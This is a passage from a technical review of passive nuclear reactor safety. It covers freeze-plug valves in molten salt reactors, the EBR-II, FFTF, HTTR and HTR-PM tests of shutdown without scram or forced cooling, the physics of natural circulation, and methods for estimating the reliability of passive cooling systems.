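| 1 cm | 140 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 5 cm | 375 seconds | 345 seconds |
| 10 cm | 715 seconds | 1,310 seconds |
| 15 cm | 1,295 seconds | More than 2,000 seconds |
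| 20 cm | 1,910 seconds | More than 2,000 seconds |

The plug melts slowly because the salt above it hardly moves once the pumps stop, and still salt conducts heat poorly. Heat takes roughly L²/α to travel a distance L, where α is the material's thermal diffusivity. For 10 centimeters, that is about eight hours through liquid salt and 36 minutes through the metal of the pipe, using the properties that Tiberga and colleagues list. Most of the heat therefore arrives through the pipe wall.

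Colder plugs are less likely to melt by accident but take longer to open. At 10 centimeters from the core, a single plug melted in 570 seconds when it started 5 °C below its melting point and in 1,110 seconds when it started 25 °C below. Moving the plug closer to the core would melt it faster but leave too little room for cooling equipment and expose the plug to temperature swings that could open it during normal operation. Tiberga and colleagues concluded that a plug melted only by decay heat is "likely to be unfeasible."

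The model ignored heat carried by moving salt and by radiation, so real plugs might melt faster. Its estimate for the seven-plug version was also pessimistic. Frozen salt on top of the copper plate delays full melting, but the edges of the plugs melt much earlier, and some fuel could begin to drain then. However, a partly melted plug can obstruct the pipe and slow the drain considerably. Only a simulation of melting and draining together could settle how serious this obstruction is.

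An earlier calculation by van Tuyll (2016) was more optimistic, at 118 to 124 seconds for melting and draining combined. Draining accounted for 78 seconds of that, so the disagreement is mainly about melting. Tiberga and colleagues describe the early work on this design as very preliminary and not free of errors.

Researchers in Grenoble, France, have built a valve that stores heat in steel blocks next to the pipe during normal operation. If all power fails, the stored heat melts the plug sooner than decay heat from the core would. The European project turned to this approach to keep the valve passive. If electricity is still available in an accident, operators of the European reactor could use active valves instead. The Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics chose a design closer to the original Oak Ridge valve for China's thorium reactor program, and has used a prototype successfully in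 a high-temperature salt loop.

Even if the plug opens on time, the fuel continues to produce decay heat in the drain tank. Van Tuyll's drain rate implies about 18 cubic meters of salt, and the decay-heat formula that Tiberga and colleagues used gives about 1.7 MW per cubic meter after 1,000 seconds, so the tank would have to handle about 30 MW. In *Thermal study of the emergency draining tank of molten salt reactor*, Péniguel (2024) examined a tank built around a grid of hexagonal cooling assemblies, which must keep the salt subcritical and remove enough heat to protect the tank's metal walls.

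## Tests of reactors left to shut themselves down

On April 3, 1986, staff at EBR-II in Idaho twice cut off the reactor's cooling at full power and left the control rods where they were. Both times the chain reaction died away by itself. Planchon and colleagues recall critics objecting that nobody could prove this kind of safety by experiment without risking serious damage to a reactor. The EBR-II staff reduced that risk with years of preparation and special equipment, both of which affect how far the results apply to other reactors.

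### How EBR-II worked up to full power

EBR-II produced 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity. Its core, two main coolant pumps and heat exchanger sat in a large pool of sodium. A secondary sodium loop carried heat from the exchanger to the steam generator. A small auxiliary pump with a battery could add to the flow through the core after a shutdown.

The staff had been testing the plant's cooling since 1974. Between 1984 and 1986 they ran 19 tests of natural circulation, in which differences in density move the sodium without pumps. One test combined a complete loss of pumping at full power with an ordinary scram. They also raised and lowered the coolant flow by 30 percent and varied the inlet temperature to measure how strongly each change affected reactivity.

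The staff then ran 19 loss-of-flow tests without scram. The first six, in May 1985, started from 16.7 percent power, and later ones started from 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent. Instrumented fuel assemblies measured the temperature and flow of the sodium inside the core. After each test, the staff compared the measurements with their predictions and resolved any differences before running the next.

The predictions depended heavily on how long the pumps took to stop. A pump with a lot of rotational energy keeps pushing sodium through the core while feedback reduces the power. The table gives the predicted peak temperature of the cladding, the steel tube around the fuel, for three tests from full power. The figures include an allowance for uncertainty, so they are upper estimates.

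| Time for the main pumps to stop | Auxiliary pump | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | Off | 604 °C |
| 300 seconds | Off | 672 °C |
| 95 seconds | On battery | 802 °C |

EBR-II's usual temperature limit for a foreseeable disturbance was 715 °C, so the 95-second test needed a new limit. The staff heated fuel in furnaces and ran a test assembly in the reactor at high temperature until its cladding failed, which released fission gas harmlessly. These experiments supported a limit that accounted for how long the fuel stayed hot, and the staff expected no fuel failures in the final tests.

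### What protected the reactor during the tests

A normal scram would have ended a loss-of-flow test as soon as it began. The staff therefore bypassed the trips for low flow and high assembly outlet temperature, and replaced them with a special overtemperature scram. This scram used sensors in an assembly called XX09, and any two of the scram's four channels could trip the reactor. It met all the plant's requirements for safety equipment. A key switch activated it and bypassed the normal trips at the same time.

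The staff also switched off the motors that could withdraw control rods, and modified the pump controls. Each main pump drew its power from a motor-generator set, and the new controls kept the two connected as they slowed down, so energy stored in the spinning generator kept the pump turning for about 95 seconds. For the 300-second tests, the controls lowered the pump speed along a programmed curve to imitate a future plant with heavier pumps. In the riskier tests, a computer compared the actual pump speed with the planned speed, and would have dropped a control rod if a pump had slowed too quickly. This monitor did not count as safety-grade equipment, but it could have limited damage to the fuel.

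### The two tests of April 3

The loss-of-flow test simulated a plant-wide blackout in which the rods also failed to drop. With the reactor at full power, the staff cut the electricity to the main and secondary pumps and left the auxiliary pump on its battery. Flow fell faster than power at first, so the sodium in the core heated up. Thermal expansion of the core then reduced the power, and the sodium leaving the core cooled back toward its normal operating temperature.

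Planchon and colleagues plot the measured temperatures but do not list the peak values. The sodium temperature near the top of the core agreed well with their best estimate, and all the peaks stayed well below the limits set by the fuel and by sodium boiling. The 802 °C in the table is a cautious prediction for the hottest cladding, and no measured temperature was that high.

The loss-of-heat-sink test, run the same day, was much gentler. The staff stopped the secondary pump, then reversed its voltage to keep temperature differences from moving the sodium in the loop. They also blocked the automatic opening of the coolers that normally remove heat from the pool after a shutdown. The main pumps kept running. Fission had stopped by the time the inlet temperature rose about 42 °C, as the feedback equation predicts. The temperature at the top of the core fell from its full-power value without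 first rising. This test needed no new hardware, and the normal scrams remained in service.

Neither test damaged the core or the plant. The results are strong evidence that feedback can shut down a small metal-fueled reactor when cooling fails, but the loss-of-flow result depends on the pumps slowing down gradually. According to the staff's analysis, if the pumps had stopped rapidly in one of the higher-power tests, the special scram would have had to drop the rods to keep temperatures within limits. A plant that relies on this result therefore needs a reliably gradual pump rundown as much as it needs the reactivity feedback.

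The tests covered only cooling failures. Planchon and colleagues left accidents that raise power, such as an unwanted rod withdrawal, to future experiments. They relied on calculations to claim that larger metal-fueled reactors would behave similarly.

### Rapsodie and the Fast Flux Test Facility

France's Rapsodie reactor underwent a loss-of-flow test without scram in 1983. Lucoff calls the test the first attempt to show that feedback and natural circulation could protect the core of a liquid-metal-cooled reactor.

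Tests at the Fast Flux Test Facility followed in July 1986, with the reactor's nine gas expansion modules in place. The reactor was much larger than EBR-II, and its oxide fuel made a loss of flow harder to withstand. The staff removed the automatic scram that normally follows a pump failure and revised the other trips to provide comparable protection.

In one series of tests, experimenters stopped the main pump motors at powers from 10 to 50 percent, while small backup motors maintained 9 percent of normal flow. The peak temperature was about 493 °C. They then repeated the tests with the backup motors off, so that only natural circulation moved the sodium. In the test from 50 percent power (200 MW), the sodium temperature at the outlet of the monitored assembly peaked at about 510 °C.

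Measuring these peaks required new sensors. Most of the facility's outlet thermocouples sat in gas-filled tubes and had a response time of about four minutes. Engineers placed faster ones, with a response time of about three seconds, directly in the sodium above two assemblies.

The team's pre-test computer model treated the whole core as one coolant channel and predicted too high a temperature, partly because it could not represent sodium shifting between assemblies as natural circulation took over. A later model with six channels predicted a peak within 22 °C of the measured one, but about 40 seconds too late.

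The modules' effect on reactivity was so large that it hid the effects of the core's own expansion. The tests are therefore good evidence that the modules work, but provide little evidence of how the reactor would have behaved without them. Lucoff recommended further tests with the modules removed. The tests also went no higher than half power, so they do not show that a large oxide-fueled reactor can survive a loss of flow from full power.

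### Japan's high-temperature reactor

The High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) produces up to 30 MW of heat. Helium cools its core of graphite blocks, which absorb a lot of heat as they warm up, so events that last minutes in a sodium-cooled reactor can take hours in the HTTR.

The HTTR's staff began with tests that raised power. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a series in which operators pulled the central pair of control rods out by 20 to 40 millimeters. From 24 MW, power rose immediately, peaked, then settled somewhat above its starting level. Pulling the rods out faster produced a higher peak, but the final power depended only on how far they moved. These tests cover a type of accident that the 1986 EBR-II tests left out, though only in a mild form. The rods moved a small fraction of the core's 2.9-meter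 height, and the staff had cut power to the drives of the other 15 pairs.

The next three tests ran without forced cooling, with all the helium circulators stopped and the control rods held in place. *LOFC*, a project summary from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, dates them to December 2010, January 2022 and March 2024. The 2011 earthquake and the safety review that followed caused most of the gap between the first two.

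The 2010 test started at 9 MW. JAEA's *Safety Demonstration Tests Using the HTTR* (2012) reports that power fell to practically zero and the fuel temperature did not rise much. Water-cooled panels around the reactor vessel kept removing heat. In 2022 the staff started from 9 MW again but switched off the panels' cooling system as well. In 2024 they left it on and started from the full 30 MW.

For the 2024 test, operators selected a special mode that locked the control rods at their full-power positions and prevented anyone from restarting the circulators. The mode also raised the helium temperature that would trip the reactor and delayed the low-flow trips for 17 hours. Operators could still scram the reactor by hand.

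Power fell below 1 percent about 13 minutes after the circulators stopped. It stayed there for hours while the core cooled and its xenon-135 decayed, both of which added reactivity. After about 14 hours the reactor became critical again, and power rose to about 2.5 percent before settling near 1.2 percent, or 0.36 MW. Operators inserted the rods after 16.5 hours, so they observed this steady state for less than two and a half hours.

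The reactor was stable at that point, but it had not shut down. A calculation made before the test had predicted that the reactor would become critical again but settle below 1 percent.

Nagasumi and colleagues compare the 0.36 MW of reactor power with the roughly 0.7 MW that the panels removed, and conclude that the reactor would not have heated up. Decay heat makes the margin smaller. The formula for decay heat gives at most 0.23 MW after 14 hours:

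30 MW × 0.066 × 50,400^−0.2 ≈ 0.23 MW

The total is then about 0.59 MW, still less than 0.7 MW. The researchers' own calculations suggested that the core might slowly warm after 17 hours, but that the fuel would stay below its 1,600 °C design limit.

The vessel surface cooled throughout the test and never approached its 440 °C limit. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that the calculated fuel temperature rose briefly at the start and later held steady at about 800 °C.

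An automatic controller normally moves the HTTR's control rods to keep power constant, but the test mode turned it off. The loss-of-cooling tests therefore show how the reactor behaves when the rods fail to move. They did not cover the case where a controller withdraws the rods and counteracts the feedback.

### China's cooling tests, with the rods in

In 2023 engineers led by Tsinghua University in Beijing tested both reactors of the HTR-PM, the Shidaowan plant that uses balls of coated fuel, while each was producing 200 MW of heat. World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* dates the first test to August 13, but Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, an announcement from the Tsinghua institute that ran the tests, dates it to August 23. The second test took place on September 1.

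Engineers at a Chinese reactor switched off the helium circulator and the feedwater pump and monitored the temperatures for 50 hours. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that the temperature rose to around 900 °C, then fell and leveled off. The fuel's limit is 1,620 °C.

According to GRS, the loss of cooling triggered a scram, and the shutdown rods went in and helped to stop the chain reaction. Reactivity feedback also reduced power, but because the rods were inserted, the test cannot show whether feedback alone would have shut the reactor down. The test examined decay heat removal, whereas the HTTR tests also simulated a failed scram.

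The Tsinghua team said its tests demonstrated inherent safety at commercial scale for the first time. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* describes inherent safety in this type of reactor as the ability to settle at a very low power by itself and to lose decay heat without active cooling. The tests provide direct evidence only for the removal of decay heat.

That result is still important because heat removal becomes harder as reactors get larger. The decay-heat formula gives up to 2.6 MW for a 200 MW reactor one hour after shutdown, and up to 1.2 MW after 50 hours. The HTR-PM can get rid of this heat partly because its core produces only about 3.2 MW per cubic meter, roughly a thirtieth of that of a commercial pressurized water reactor.

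GRS accepts that the HTR-PM has inherently safe characteristics but objects to calling the whole reactor inherently safe. A design that rules out one kind of accident can still allow others. In the HTR-PM, the steam generator's water is at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leak could let water or steam into the core. That would add reactivity, corrode the graphite and open safety valves. Air could also damage the graphite, although GRS expects a large early inflow only if two leaks occur at once, which is unlikely. The plant has measures to limit the effects of a water leak, such as placing the steam generator below the reactor. The 2023 tests did not involve either type of leak. The engineers also controlled the helium pressure during the tests to protect the equipment, so the evidence that the core would stay cool after losing its helium comes from calculations.

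### The tests compared

The temperatures below are for different parts of each reactor, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. Rapsodie is missing because Lucoff gives no figures for it.

| Test | Starting power | What failed or was off | What stayed available | Peak temperature | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II loss of flow, 1986 | 62.5 MW | Main and secondary pumps; rods not inserted | Slow pump rundown, battery pump, special scram | Cladding: up to 802 °C predicted | Shut down by feedback |
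| EBR-II loss of heat sink, 1986 | 62.5 MW | Secondary flow and shutdown coolers; rods not inserted | Main pumps, normal scrams | No rise at the top of the core | Shut down by feedback, with a warmer sodium pool |
| Fast Flux Test Facility, 1986 | Up to 200 MW | Main pumps and backup motors; rods not inserted | Gas expansion modules, revised scrams | Outlet sodium: about 510 °C | Natural circulation |
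| HTTR, 2010 | 9 MW | Circulators; rods locked | Vessel cooling | Fuel: no large rise calculated | Stable after becoming critical again |
| HTTR, 2022 | 9 MW | Circulators and vessel cooling; rods locked | Natural heat loss from the vessel | Not reported | Stable after becoming critical again |
| HTTR, 2024 | 30 MW | Circulators; rods locked | Vessel cooling, manual scram | Fuel: below 1,600 °C, calculated | Critical at about 1.2% power |
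| HTR-PM, 2023 | 200 MW in each of two reactors | Circulator and feedwater pump | Control rods, helium pressure control, natural heat loss | About 900 °C | Shut down by rods and feedback, cooling naturally |

The HTR-PM tests involved the most decay heat. The EBR-II and 2024 HTTR tests tested feedback most severely because they began at full power with no rods inserted. No test in the table involved a failed scram at full power in a commercial-scale reactor.

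### Why zero-power tests leave cooling untested

Several new American reactors started their first chain reactions in 2026 under the Department of Energy's Reactor Pilot Program, which aimed to have at least three test reactors critical by July 4. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 and Valar Atomics' Ward 250 reached criticality in June (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Deployable Energy's Unity was the third, meeting the target. Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X followed in July, and Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas reached criticality by early August (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026).

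The Mark-0, Ward 250 and Aalo-X runs were zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces so little heat that the reactor stays below its operating temperature and needs no coolant to carry heat away.

Such a test can show whether the core becomes critical with the expected fuel load and rod positions, and measure how much reactivity each rod controls. These are essential checks on the calculations for a new core. But the fuel hardly warms up, so the reactor does not have to limit its own power through feedback.

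A reactor run at very low power also has almost no decay heat. At 100 watts, its decay heat just after shutdown would be at most about 7 watts, which could escape from almost any structure. After a long run at 5 MW, the same reactor would start with about 330 kilowatts of decay heat, and only then would switching off the cooling be a serious test.

In September 2026, Westinghouse reported that an experiment for its eVinci microreactor had reached zero-power criticality at 663 °C. The team also measured reactivity at up to 1,011 °C with the core subcritical, according to World Nuclear News' *eVinci sets temperature record during zero-power criticality tests* (2026). Designers can use such measurements to check how reactivity changes with temperature, which they need to know to predict feedback. The measurements cannot show how quickly the fuel and structure would heat up after a cooling failure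 at full power, or whether eVinci's heat pipes would carry enough heat away. EBR-II's staff also measured feedback, but then ran the reactor at progressively higher power and cut off its cooling.

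## Cooling by natural circulation and how reliable it is

After fission stops, decay heat still has to get from the fuel to air or water outside the plant. Passive cooling systems move it without pumps, mostly by natural circulation. The force that moves the fluid is small, so minor faults can matter.

### Three paths out of the reactor

The BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor from GE Hitachi, sends its decay heat to pools above the reactor. Steam rises from the reactor vessel into heat exchangers submerged in a pool, condenses and drains back to the core. The pool water boils, and its steam escapes to the atmosphere. The plant has three of these loops. According to *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems* (Galushin, Trundle and colleagues, 2026), each loop can remove 33 MW, enough to cool the core by itself. A valve in the return pipe must open before the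 flow can start.

The amount of water in the pool sets the time limit. In *Reliability analysis of passive residual heat removal system*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar system on the steam generators of a 3,050 MW pressurized water reactor. Its designers intended it to work for 72 hours, and in the simulation its tank was nearly dry after about 70. Such a reactor, by the decay-heat formula, gives off as much heat in the three days after shutdown as in 20 minutes at full power, enough to boil away roughly 1,500 tonnes of water starting at 40 °C. "Walk-away safe" here means safe for about three days, after which someone has to refill the tank.

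Some sodium-cooled reactors lose heat through the wall of the reactor vessel. Sodium circulates between the core and the wall, and heat radiates from the vessel across a gas-filled gap to an outer guard vessel. Outside air flows in through ducts, warms up against the guard vessel and rises through a chimney. The air never runs out, so this cooling can continue indefinitely if the ducts stay clear and the sodium stays in the vessel. For the first hours after shutdown, however, the core produces more decay heat than the air removes, so the sodium has to absorb the difference without getting too hot.

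This method suits small reactors. If every dimension of a core and its vessel doubles, heat production rises eightfold at the same power density, but the wall's area rises only fourfold. Larger sodium reactors often use separate loops instead. India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor has four, each able to remove 8 MW, according to the IAEA's *Progress in Methodologies for the Assessment of Passive Safety System Reliability* (2014). Sodium in each loop carries heat from the reactor pool to an air-cooled heat exchanger about 42 meters higher, and a 30-meter stack draws air through the exchanger.

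In a gas-cooled reactor such as China's HTR-PM, the coolant does not have to flow to remove heat from the core. Heat spreads from one fuel ball to the next by conduction and radiation, then crosses the surrounding graphite to the steel vessel, which passes it to a cooling system in the cavity around it. "Walk-away safe" means that the fuel should stay below its limit of 1,620 °C even if the helium stops circulating and nobody acts. The 2023 tests followed this cooling for 50 hours. The cooling has no set time limit, but the cavity must keep losing heat or the concrete around the vessel will slowly warm up.

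To make this work, designers have to limit the reactor's power, power density and core diameter, according to Power Magazine. A simple estimate shows why. In a long cylinder that produces heat evenly and has reached a steady temperature, the center is hotter than the edge by:

ΔT = qR²/4k

Here q is the heat produced per cubic meter, R is the radius and k is the thermal conductivity. One day after shutdown, a core designed for 3.2 MW per cubic meter produces about 15 kilowatts per cubic meter. With a radius of 1.5 meters and an assumed conductivity of 15 watts per meter per °C, the temperature difference is about 560 °C. Doubling the radius would raise it to about 2,250 °C, far too hot for the fuel.

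### How weak the driving force is

In a natural circulation loop, the column of cold fluid on one side is heavier than the column of hot fluid on the other. The difference in weight pushes the fluid around with a pressure of:

Δp = Δρ·g·H

Δρ is the difference in density, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and H is the height of the cooler above the heater. Water at 280 °C is roughly 50 kg/m³ less dense than water at 250 °C. With the cooler 10 meters above the heater, that gives:

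50 × 9.81 × 10 ≈ 4,900 Pa, or about 5 kPa

A main coolant pump supplies far more pressure. Each of EBR-II's pumps could raise sodium by 200 feet, according to Planchon, Singer and colleagues (1985), in *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests*. This is equivalent to about 515 kPa, a hundred times the pressure in the water loop. Loops that carry steam up and water down, like those of the BWRX-300, have a much larger density difference than the water loop, and so a higher driving pressure.

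The flow settles at the rate where friction uses up the driving pressure. In turbulent flow, friction grows roughly with the square of the mass flow, ṁ, so the balance is:

Δρ·g·H = R·ṁ²

R now stands for the resistance of all the pipes, bends and valves. The density difference depends on how much the fluid heats up. If the loop carries heat Q, and the fluid has specific heat c, density ρ and expansion coefficient β, then:

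ΔT = Q/(ṁ·c)

Δρ = ρ·β·ΔT = ρ·β·Q/(ṁ·c)

Putting this into the balance and solving for the flow gives:

ṁ = (ρ·β·g·H·Q / (c·R))^(1/3)

The flow therefore grows with the cube root of the heat. Doubling the heat increases the flow by only 26 percent, so the fluid's temperature rises 59 percent more on each pass. In slow, smooth flow, friction is proportional to the flow, so the flow grows with the square root of the heat instead.

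Such a weak push is enough after shutdown because decay heat is small and friction falls quickly as the flow slows. EBR-II's heat exchanger was only about 5.5 meters above the reactor inlet. At the normal temperature rise of 102 °C, the sodium's density falls by about 24 kg/m³, which gives a driving pressure of at most 1.3 kPa, or 0.25 percent of the pump's. When decay heat is 1 percent of full power, the flow as a fraction of normal is about:

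(0.0025 × 0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 0.03

With 1 percent of the heat and 3 percent of the flow, the sodium heats up only a third as much as in normal operation.

The equation also shows that the loop partly corrects itself. If something slows the flow, the fluid spends longer in the core and gets hotter, which increases the buoyancy driving the flow. But this correction works by raising temperatures, and it has limits. The table gives some examples, for the 5 kPa water loop except where noted.

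| Disturbance | Effect |
|---|---|
| Gas fills 0.6 meters of the height of the cold pipe | Cancels the whole driving pressure |
| Partly closed valve doubles the loop's resistance | 21% less flow, 26% larger temperature rise |
| Blocked tubes and deposits cut the flow area by 39% throughout the loop | 28% less flow, 39% larger temperature rise |
| Outside air warms from 20 to 40 °C, with air in a 30-meter stack at 200 °C | Driving pressure on the air falls from 135 to 112 Pa |

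An extra 5 kPa pressure drop across a valve would make almost no difference in a pumped loop, but much smaller pressures affect the air stack. A wind of 10 meters per second can exert about 60 Pa, nearly half the stack's driving pressure, so designers have to shape the inlets and outlet to keep wind from opposing the flow.

Some faults affect heat transfer more than flow. Gas that collects in a condenser keeps steam away from the cold tubes, and deposits on the tubes insulate them. A warmer pool or warmer air raises the temperature of the whole loop, including the fuel, even if the flow stays the same.

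Natural circulation also has to get started. In the most severe of EBR-II's natural circulation tests with a scram, the staff cut power to all the pumps with the reactor at full power. The scram cooled the core almost to its inlet temperature and filled the pipe above it with cooler sodium, which at first weakened the force driving the flow. The pumps stopped after about 50 seconds, decay heat warmed the sodium again and the flow recovered. The temperatures closely matched the predictions. Heat spreading between fuel assemblies, and flow shifting toward the hotter ones, cut the peak temperature rise by at least half. Planchon and colleagues concluded that future sodium reactors might not need safety-grade pumps for decay heat.

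Results from a small test loop are difficult to apply to a full-size plant. *Simulation of Single-Phase Natural Circulation within the BEPU Framework* (2024) attributes much of this difficulty to the fact that reduced-scale experiments cannot reproduce every part of an accident. For example, a shorter loop has less driving pressure, but its valves and bends may use up a larger share of that pressure.

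### When every part works but cooling fails

A functional failure occurs when every component works as designed but the system still does not do its job. In a passive cooling loop, the valves may be open and the pipes intact, yet the flow is too weak to keep the fuel or vessel below its temperature limit. Ordinary reliability data cover pumps that fail to start and valves that stick, but not this kind of failure.

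Engineers use a computer model of the plant to estimate the probability that natural circulation will fail to cool the reactor adequately. They assign a range and a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as friction, decay heat and air temperature. They then run the model many times, drawing a new random value for each input before each run, and check whether any temperature exceeds its limit. If this happens in n of N runs, the estimated probability of failure is n/N.

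Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many runs. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√n, where n is the number of failures observed, so getting the error down to 10 percent takes about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million demands, that means 100 million runs, and a single run can take hours.

A European project developed this approach into Reliability Methods for Passive Safety Functions (RMPS). Analysts first define one accident, the system's task and a measurable limit for failure. They build a realistic model rather than a deliberately pessimistic one, and identify the inputs that matter most. They then estimate the probability of failure and add it to the plant's overall risk study, treating natural circulation as another component that could fail. They must repeat this for each type of accident because the conditions in the loop differ.

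Researchers at India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre objected to giving operating conditions a probability distribution, because pressure in a power plant doesn't usually vary at random, as the diameter of a mass-produced part does, but departs from its normal value when a controller, valve or pump has failed. In their method, Assessment of Passive System Reliability (APSRA), analysts first map the combinations of conditions in which cooling would fail and check this "failure surface" against experiments. They then trace each departure from normal back to the equipment that could cause it. If the water entering the core is too warm, for instance, a failed pump or control valve may have reduced the supply of cooler feedwater. They use the failure rates of that equipment to calculate the probability that cooling will fail.

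The RMPS developers replied that a loop can fail even when it starts within its design conditions, because the physical processes interact in complex ways. It can also succeed when it starts outside them. APSRA leaves out both possibilities by treating the failure surface as exact. According to the IAEA, the two groups could not agree at a 2006 meeting on how to define the reliability of a passive system. The French team considered the methods complementary, which seems right. Equipment records are better evidence about why a pressure might change, but uncertainty about friction or heat transfer does not come from broken equipment.

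### A sodium reactor that failed more often with its pumps on

An Indian study of the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor used RMPS with 30 uncertain inputs. It assumed a deliberately harsh accident in which the plant lost its steam system and all its sodium pumps. Only two of the four cooling loops worked for the first two hours, and one worked after that.

To save time, the researchers fitted simple formulas to 100 runs of the full model. They used the formulas only to sort thousands of possible inputs into five groups by how close they came to failure, then ran the full model on 200 cases from each group. Those 1,000 runs gave an estimate of about 1,400 failures per million demands, which agreed well with the result of 10,000 ordinary random runs. However, at that rate 10,000 runs would contain only about 14 failures, so the check had an error of roughly a quarter.

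The limits in the table are looser for the rarest accidents than for somewhat more frequent ones. For example, the metal tubes of fuel stored inside the vessel may reach 950 °C in the rarest accidents but only 650 °C in the more frequent ones.

| Cooling loops available | Looser limits, pumps off | Looser limits, pumps on for 4 hours | Stricter limits, pumps off | Stricter limits, pumps on for 4 hours |
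|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for 2 hours, then one | 1,300 | 21,600 | 800,000 | 113,000 |
| Two for 4 hours, then one | 61 | 2,000 | 800,000 | 14,000 |
| Three throughout | Under 1 | Under 1 | 160,000 | 0.9 |
| Four throughout | Under 1 | Under 1 | 71,000 | About 0.1 |

Under the looser limits, running the main sodium pumps made failure on demand about 17 times as likely in the harshest case. The pumps spread heat into the cooler part of the sodium pool, which cooled the hot part. The passive loops draw heat from the hot part, so they circulated more slowly and removed less heat in the first hours, when two of them were still available.

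The temperature limits that define failure matter even more. With all four loops working and the pumps off, the system fails less than once in a million demands under the looser limits and 7 percent of the time under the stricter ones. A reliability figure for a passive system therefore means little unless the accident and the temperature limit are specified.

### Faster models and their errors

Most analysts now replace the full model with a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of full runs. But a surrogate can be accurate for typical cases and wrong for the rare ones that determine the failure probability. In one example the IAEA gives, 20,000 full runs of a simple heat-transport loop gave an estimate of 6,700 failures per million. With a linear surrogate, the estimate was only 100 when the surrogate was fitted around the average inputs, and 7,000 when it was fitted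 near the point of failure.

Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission applied this lesson in a variant called RMPS+. Analysts use a surrogate model to find cases close to failure, run those cases in the full model, and refit the surrogate with the new results. They repeat these steps until the answer stops changing.

Li and colleagues used a small neural network as a surrogate for the full model. They ran the full model 100 times, varying nine inputs, including reactor power, tube diameter and water temperature, then trained the network on 90 of the runs and tested it on the other 10. They found no failures within the normal input ranges, even in a worst case with blocked tubes, heavy deposits and a tank at 40 °C. They then added a delay of up to a minute in opening a steam generator safety valve. With this delay, they used the network to estimate a failure probability of 0.035 percent,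 which had stabilized by 100,000 samples.

This is good evidence that the system has a wide margin, but the 0.035 percent is less certain than you might expect from the number of samples. The network's predictions were within 1 percent of the full model's, or about 6 °C at these temperatures, and the result depends on the few cases nearest the limit. To save time, the batch runs covered only the first hour, when the coolant is hottest, so the probability does not include the tank running dry days later. The listed inputs also allow tank water as warm as 70 °C, well above the 40 °C in the stated worst case.

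Fast surrogates can also help analysts choose better inputs. *A differentiable PCA-GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (2026) infers input values from the measured behavior of NACIE, an Italian test loop in which a liquid lead-bismuth alloy circulates naturally. The surrogate replaces a slow thermal model, making it practical to try many input values and find those that best reproduce the test. The resulting input distributions are based on measurements, though from one electrically heated loop and not a reactor.

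### Judging the inputs or judging the answer

Without such measurements, experts have to choose the distributions. If they have no reason to prefer any value in a range, RMPS lets them treat all values as equally likely. Small differences in these choices can have large effects. If the peak temperature follows a normal distribution and the limit is four standard deviations above the average, the chance of exceeding the limit is 32 per million. If the spread is actually 25 percent wider than the experts estimated, the chance is 690 per million, more than 20 times as high.

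In *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis*, a review for the Electric Power Research Institute, Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues (2026) report that the treatment of uncertainty can change reliability estimates by orders of magnitude. Regulators generally use these estimates as supporting evidence and focus more on whether a plant has adequate safety margins. Under the guidance, analysts should document their choices and check whether inputs depend on each other, because treating dependent inputs as independent can distort the result.

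Tyrväinen, Immonen and Helminen (2026), in *Reliability Estimation Method for SMR Passive Safety Systems*, argue that thousands of simulation runs are often not worth the effort. If none of the runs fail, analysts have to guess the shape of the distribution's tail, the part that matters. Varying the inputs also does not reveal errors in the model. They recommend listing the possible accidents systematically and having experts judge the chance of failure in each, with a few simulations aimed at finding the conditions in which cooling fails.

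They tried this on a small Finnish district-heating reactor whose containment vessel sits in a pool of water. For each accident, experts chose the probability that cooling would fail from fixed categories, which ranged from 0.1 per million, for accidents in which cooling "cannot fail", to certain failure. They assigned 1 percent to a leak at the bottom of the containment vessel. This approach makes it easy to see which accidents are dangerous. But the experts are estimating the failure probability directly, and that estimate is harder to check against an experiment than a range for friction or water temperature.

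Galushin and colleagues took the opposite approach for the BWRX-300 and arrived at the same figure of 0.1 per million. In 93 runs of a reactor trip, the peak fuel-tube temperature averaged 296 °C and varied by only about 0.05 °C, compared with a limit of 1,204 °C. Every distribution they fitted gave a failure probability of practically zero. But 93 runs without a failure show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability is below about 3 percent, and the runs left out trapped gas and interactions between the loops. Galushin and colleagues considered zero inappropriate and chose 0.1 per million, partly because a study of another reactor had reached a similar figure. Tyrväinen and colleagues likewise note that others had used the same figure for similar systems. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weak evidence for the figure.

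In the BWRX-300 study, making natural circulation 100 times less reliable raised the risk of core damage by only 0.6 percent. The three-loop system had a failure probability of 0.25 per million, mostly from equipment faults and maintenance. The model assumed that circulation would fail independently in each loop, so even at the higher failure probability of 10 per million per loop, the chance of circulation failing in all three was one in a million billion. If a single cause, such as gas released from the reactor, had a 10 in a million chance of stopping all three loops, the system would be about 40 times as likely to fail.

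## The valves and signals that passive cooling still needs

The BWRX-300's cooling loops cannot start until a valve opens in each return pipe. Most passive cooling systems have a similar part that must move or receive a signal before gravity and heat can drive the flow.

According to the IAEA, a system changing from normal operation to its safety function needs a trigger, a force to make the change, and a way to keep working afterwards. A fully passive system provides all three itself. The agency sorts passive systems into four categories, from A, the most passive, to D.

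| Category | Moving fluid | Moving parts | Outside signal | Stored energy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Not needed | Core that loses heat only by conduction and radiation |
| B | Yes | No | No | Heat or height of the fluid | Air rising past a hot containment wall |
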